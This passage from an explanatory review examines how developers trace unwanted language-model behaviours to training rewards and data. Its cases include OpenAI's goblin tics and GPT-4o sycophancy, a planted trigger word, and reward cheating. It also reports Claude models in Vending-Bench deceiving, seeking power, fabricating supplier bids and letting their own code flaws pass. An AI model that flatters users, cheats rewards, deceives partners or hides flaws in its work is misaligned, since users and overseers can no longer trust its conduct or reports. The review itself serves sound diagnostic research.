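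Another reason for caution is that the sampling term leaves out part of the sampling effect. In practice, Liu and colleagues calculate how the shift changes the probability of each action in the recorded states, but not how it changes which states the policy reaches. In tasks where an early choice leads to very different states, the omitted part could be most of the effect.

The sampling term did seem to help in FrozenLake, where the loss is much less sharply curved and the learning rate was 50 times higher than for the two robots. Estimates that included the term had a correlation of 0.69 with the results of removing samples and retraining, compared with 0.46 for estimates without it and 0.54 for TracIn. The last two figures have standard errors of about 0.16, so the advantage is uncertain, but it is in the direction the theory predicts.

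For a developer, rare discoveries are probably the most important case. Suppose a model finds a way to cheat, and the first reward for cheating makes it cheat more in later rounds. If the developer cancels that reward and replays the run with the same later data, those data still contain hundreds of rewarded cheats, so the model learns to cheat anyway and the first reward looks unimportant. If the developer instead collects the later data again from the altered model, the result depends on whether that model rediscovers the cheat. If each response has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing it and the run has 10,000 responses left, this happens in 63 percent of runs. If the chance is one in a million, it happens in only 1 percent, so the first reward has a very large effect. A habit that grows during training, like the mentions of goblins in OpenAI's models, could develop in a similar way.

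Long runs, large updates and weak limits on policy change should all widen the gap between the results of replaying the recorded data and those of collecting new data. To look for this gap, researchers could plant a rare behaviour, cancel its first reward and repeat the rest of the run many times, collecting new data each time.

### Choosing prompts and responses for language models

Such experiments take a lot of compute with language models because generating responses is slow. In *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured about 320 seconds to generate one batch with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 36 seconds to compute its gradients. Their method therefore scores prompts using responses that the starting model generates before training, several for each prompt. It reweights the tokens in these responses by how likely the current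 model is to generate them, which gives an estimate of the gradient that fresh responses would produce. A prompt scores highly if its gradient points in the same direction as the gradient for a set of validation problems.

The researchers rescored all the prompts at each stage and trained on the top 10 percent. Measured in training steps, the 1.5-billion-parameter model improved 2.66 times as fast as it did with the full dataset. After 1,000 steps, it scored 81.4 percent on school mathematics and 59.2 percent on harder competition problems, compared with 79.3 and 59.5 percent for the full dataset. Choosing prompts by the model's success rate, a much simpler method, gave 80.2 and 58.3 percent. Rescoring is also limited because it reweights stored responses from the starting model, which include no examples of any behavior the model learned only later.

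*Dynamic Important Example Mining for Reinforcement Finetuning* (Tan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) rescores the data at every update, because a sample's value changes as the model learns. The score is the dot product of a sample's gradient with the total gradient of its batch, and samples with higher scores get more weight. This improved results on reasoning benchmarks by about 1 to 6 percent and added 1.2 percent to the training time. But the score measures agreement with the rest of the batch over a single step, so a common bad habit could score higher than a rare response that would start a useful new behaviour.

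Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, instead use an outside standard, a validation set of worked answers. They compare each response's gradient with the gradient for that set, drop responses whose gradients point the opposite way, and give more weight to those that agree most. In tests on models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the method significantly improved on the baselines in 36 of 45 comparisons. The smallest model answered 46.1 percent of school mathematics questions correctly, compared with 40.3 percent under ordinary PPO. Dropping responses at random did worse than dropping those with opposing gradients. Some of the gain may come from the worked answers, which give the method information that ordinary PPO doesn't use in its updates.

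Shu and colleagues also found that, among responses that reached the right answer, flawed or nonsensical reasoning was more common in those the filter dropped than in those it kept. The filter can therefore catch some faults that a reward for correct answers misses.

### Tracing a planted habit

A score that improves training may still fail to identify which responses taught a model a particular habit. Nautiyal (2026) tested this in *Which Rollout Taught It That?* by planting a habit in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model was meant to write the made-up word "QZXBT" whenever a prompt contained another made-up word, "frobnitz". It went through a short round of SFT on ten examples and then trained with GRPO. For the first 200 steps of GRPO, some responses earned a bonus if they contained "QZXBT".

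In a closely matched earlier experiment, Nautiyal removed the responses that had earned the bonus and retrained the model. The habit became 35, 15 and 30 percentage points less common across three seeds. Removing the same number of other responses had no effect on any seed, so the habit had a concentrated cause for the attribution methods to find.

Gradient scores picked out the responses responsible for the habit at more than four times the rate of chance, but ranking training steps by gradient size alone, without any information about the habit, did as well or better on two of the three seeds. GRPO needs differences in reward to learn, and the bonus created them, so large gradients marked the steps where the model was learning something, whether or not it was the habit. Among those steps, no method did much better than chance, partly because all the responses in a step shared one gradient.

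Nautiyal then computed a separate gradient for each response in a new set and adjusted for fluency, which had predicted the habit at least as well as the gradients did. The AUROC was 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63 on the three seeds (guessing gives 0.5). When the model from the second seed wrote another set of responses, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, which is indistinguishable from chance. A researcher who did only one run could therefore have concluded either that the gradients predicted the habit after the adjustment or that they did not.

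The gradient at the made-up word gave a more consistent signal. On all three seeds, its cosine similarity to a target built from the model's other uses of the word was between 0.11 and 0.30. Averaging over a whole response seems to dilute this signal with the many tokens unrelated to the habit. Scoring individual tokens might work better, but a habit such as flattery has no single word to look for.

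## Tracing an unwanted behaviour in a released model

Nautiyal knew which responses had earned a bonus for the made-up word, and so could check the attribution methods against the right answer. A developer who notices a fault in a released model doesn't know which feedback caused it, and that feedback may come from several stages of training or even from an earlier model. The best documented search for such feedback is OpenAI's investigation of why its models kept mentioning goblins. OpenAI needed only word counts, a comparison of rewards and some knowledge of how it trains its models.

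### Finding where the goblins appeared

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for both words to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. The increases didn't seem alarming at the time. After GPT-5.4, mentions of the creatures became even more common, and OpenAI investigated again.

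A rise after a launch is a weak clue, because a new model differs from the old one in many ways. Splitting the mentions of "goblin" by context was more useful. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, which added a system prompt, and the "Nerdy" prompt contained instructions to act as a playful mentor who enjoys the strangeness of the world. Nerdy responses made up 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7 percent of the mentions. The average Nerdy response therefore had about 78 times as many mentions as the average response without that personality.

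This still doesn't show that training was responsible. A prompt that asks for playful language might produce goblin mentions in a model that was never rewarded for them. Mentions fell after OpenAI retired the personality in mid-March 2026, but that drop came from withdrawing a prompt. If the former Nerdy users then saw goblins as rarely as everyone else, total mentions would have fallen by about 66 percent without any change to the model.

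### Comparing rewards within the same task

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare responses generated during RL that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that contained neither. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It gave higher scores to the responses with either word in 76.2 percent of the audited datasets. A reward unrelated to those words would do so in about half.

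Holding the task fixed matters because some tasks earn higher scores than others. Suppose stories always score 0.8 and maths answers always score 0.4. Creature words appear in 20 of 100 stories but 1 of 100 maths answers. Pooling the tasks gives an average of 0.78 for responses with creature words and 0.58 for the rest, even though the words don't affect the score. Differences within a task are also the kind that GRPO reinforces.

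The comparison can't show whether the score rose because of the words themselves or only because of the playful style that came with them. Either would make goblins more common, but a developer who wants to keep the style and remove the goblins needs to know the cause. Replacing "goblin" with an ordinary word and scoring the same responses again would help, but OpenAI doesn't report doing this. The 76.2 percent figure is a share of datasets, so it doesn't measure how large the advantage was.

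*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a more direct test, on models trained with scores from a judge that had a hidden preference. The researchers removed only the part of the reward that differed between judges. In both set-ups, the trained model no longer picked up the preference, although the removed part made up only a few percent of the reward's variance. So a reward can pass on a preference even if almost all the variation in its scores is unrelated to it.

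### Checking for spread beyond the Nerdy prompt

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to responses written under the Nerdy prompt, which didn't explain why goblins also appeared in other conversations. The company therefore tracked goblin mentions during training with and without the prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases.

Equal proportional rises can differ greatly in absolute size. A threefold rise might take the rate from 3 to 9 percent with the prompt and from 0.04 to 0.12 percent without it. We would expect this pattern if training raised the log-odds of a rare word by the same amount in every context, since that multiplies its probability by roughly the same factor in each. The pattern also fits Tomihari's analysis, in which part of a rewarded update pushes the model towards the sampled token on any prompt.

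OpenAI measured the parallel rise but inferred that the Nerdy reward caused the goblins outside the Nerdy prompt. Other rewards were shaping the model in the same run, and some of them may have favoured creatures too. A second run without the Nerdy reward would have been much stronger evidence. OpenAI is fairly careful, writing that the evidence "suggests" transfer.

The case led to a laboratory study of when such habits spread. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned two small open models on goblin mentions and three other behaviours, each under 15 different system prompts. A model trained to mention goblins under "You are a helpful assistant" also mentioned them under other prompts, while with some other training prompts the habit appeared mostly under the training prompt itself. The researchers measured narrowness, the rate of the behaviour under the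 training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts. Narrowness tended to be greater when the training prompt's activations, measured before fine-tuning, were further from those of the default prompt. The correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B, high enough for a developer to use this distance as a warning that habits may spread before training a new personality.

Earlier training also affected the narrowness of later training. When the researchers first trained a model to respond to ordinary web text under a playful prompt as it would under the default one, narrowness fell from 61.9 to 51.3 points for goblins and from 26.0 to 5.6 for sycophancy. Goblin narrowness fell further, from 63.5 to 4.8 points, when they first taught a model to mention goblins under the default prompt. That result is weaker evidence because the model had already learned to mention goblins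 without any special prompt.

Zhao and colleagues measure narrowness as a difference in percentage points, whereas OpenAI compares proportions, so the two measures can disagree. In the threefold example, the habit has spread completely by OpenAI's measure but hardly at all by Zhao and colleagues'.

### How the habit reached GPT-5.5

GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop. Training rewards playful responses, some of which mention these creatures, so the model mentions them more often. OpenAI then reuses some of the model's responses as demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning, which strengthens the habit.

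A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate. These results support the explanation but don't show how much the examples contributed to the habit. Conmy's small Llama model learned to deny facts about China from data with almost no visible examples of the subject. A word search may therefore miss much of the data that teaches a habit, and some of the examples it finds may have little effect.

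OpenAI has removed the reward signal and filtered out training data with creature words. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so for that model it added an instruction against goblins to the Codex prompt. OpenAI gives no results for a model trained after the reward and data changes. Because it made both changes together, results from a later model won't show how much each contributed, even if that model is free of goblins.

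### Business training and dishonesty in Claude

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and two other Claude models engaged in deception and power-seeking to win in Vending-Bench 2, according to *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) by Andon Labs, the company behind the simulation. The model starts with $500 and runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year, during which it has to find suppliers and negotiate with them by email. Its score is its final bank balance.

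According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Claude Opus 4.8, training Opus 4.7 in business skills and robustness against adversarial agents "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty". Anthropic left this training out for Opus 4.8. The company says it monitors and investigates how training environments affect alignment, but it doesn't present an experiment with and without this component, so outsiders can only compare the two released models.

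Andon Labs found no deception or power-seeking in Opus 4.8, which still formed price cartels but did so less than earlier models. It also made much less money:

| Effort setting | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| High | $7,971 | $5,787 |
| Max | $10,937 | $2,992 |

Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 was easier to scam and worse at negotiating. The company doesn't say how much results varied between runs, so some of the difference may be chance.

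Anthropic also reports that Opus 4.8 was about four times less likely than Opus 4.7 to let flaws in its own code pass without comment. But it was somewhat less robust to prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads contains hidden instructions meant to hijack it. Both changes would make sense if the removed training had taught wariness and dishonesty together. Anthropic doesn't attribute either change to the removal, though, and the two models probably differ in many other ways.

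The improvement didn't last. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5, released in June, as a step back towards the earlier models. In August, TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reported that Opus 5 had reached a record average balance of $11,182 in a competitive version of the simulation while fabricating supplier bids. Yet Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 calls it the company's most aligned model so far on its automated audit. None of these sources links the relapse to a particular piece of training, but the relapse suggests that removing one component fixed one model without removing the conflict between winning the simulation and being honest in it.

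### A new reward signal in GPT-4o

The evidence is thinner for an earlier fault, in an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025. The update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that it combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially judged that these changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Users' ratings probably amplified the problem, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

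Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but changes that are harmless separately can cause a fault together. Suppose the main reward is 0.7 for a frank answer and 0.5 for a flattering one, and users rate them 0.6 and 0.9. If one change makes users' ratings 30 percent of the total reward, the frank answer still wins, by 0.67 to 0.62. Another change raises the main reward for flattery to 0.6, which is also harmless by itself, since the frank answer still gets 0.7. With both changes, however, flattery wins by 0.69 to 0.67. Testing the changes one at a time would miss the fault, for the same reason that scoring training examples one at a time misses the joint effect of a group.

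OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the standard evaluations looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. The company's measures in such trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so part of the test relied on the same signal that was part of the reward. A model that had learned to please raters would do well on that part of the test.

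OpenAI changed the system prompt within days and then restored the previous version of the model. The rollback was sensible, but it reversed every change at once. Retraining while leaving out the user ratings, and then each of the other changes, would have shown which combinations were responsible, but OpenAI's account doesn't mention any such runs.

### A working order for tracing

These investigations suggest a sequence for a developer who has access to the training data and rewards:

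1. Split the behaviour by context, such as personality, product, language or type of task. Compare rates per response, because a popular context will contain many cases of almost anything.
2. Within each task, compare the feedback on responses that show the behaviour with the feedback on responses that don't. Do this for each reward signal separately, since a total can hide one signal that pulls the other way.
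3. Measure the behaviour outside the suspected slice at several points in training, in both proportions and percentage points.
4. Alter the slice and retrain, with several seeds and a matched control.
5. Test the skills that the slice was meant to teach, along with related ones, to see what the repair costs.

The first step is hard if no existing label, such as a personality setting, separates the bad responses from the rest. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) offers a method called TURF for such cases. For each training example, a language model lists ten attributes of the query and ten of the response. Given a bad answer, TURF finds training responses that resemble it and identifies the most common attributes of their queries. These attributes suggest which feature of a prompt triggers the behaviour. The researchers tried TURF on Tülu 3, an open model. They observed faults after RL but searched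 only the SFT data, so if a reward used in RL caused a fault, the search could lead them to the wrong examples.

Retraining would test whether a suspected slice of feedback caused a fault and measure its effect, but neither company has published such a controlled comparison for these faults. Xiao and Aranguri did retrain OLMo 2 after altering its preference data, but that model is small and its data are public. For a frontier model, a developer might have to settle for repeating only the last stage of training, or for testing the slice on a smaller model, where the effect may differ.

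### Why published cases make causes look easy to find

We can't infer how often tracing works from a handful of solved cases, because companies have more reason to write about faults they have explained than about faults they haven't. Suppose developers investigate 100 faults and trace 20 of them, then publish 15 of the successes and 1 of the 80 failures. The published success rate would be 94 percent, when the real one was 20 percent. Nobody knows the actual numbers.

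How chatbots came to overuse words such as "delve" remains unsettled. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, October 2026), a review, cites a 2024 study that identified 21 overused words in scientific abstracts. That study's comparisons of models suggested that preference training may have contributed. The review also found few comparable measurements for the newest models, so it is hard to tell whether a given habit has faded, let alone why.

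The goblin mentions were unusually easy to trace. Anyone could count them with a text search, most of them appeared under one labelled personality, and that personality had its own reward. Even so, the company, which had full access to the model and its training data, took months to find the source, and by then the next model had picked up the same behaviour. Excessive caution and subtle dishonesty have no single word to search for, and many rewards may each affect them slightly.

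Some faults also cannot be traced to any part of the training feedback, because the developer never gave the feedback that would have prevented them. For instance, the safety training of Anthropic's Claude 4 models consisted mostly of ordinary chats, and deleting some of those chats would not have taught the models how to behave as agents.

The search is even harder without access to the rewards. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) treats finding the cause of a fault as an identification problem. Two reward functions can lead to identical outputs during training but very different behaviour in new situations, so outputs alone may not reveal which one a model learned from. The paper recommends finding all the reward functions that fit the observed behaviour and using them to bound the probability of harmful actions in new situations.
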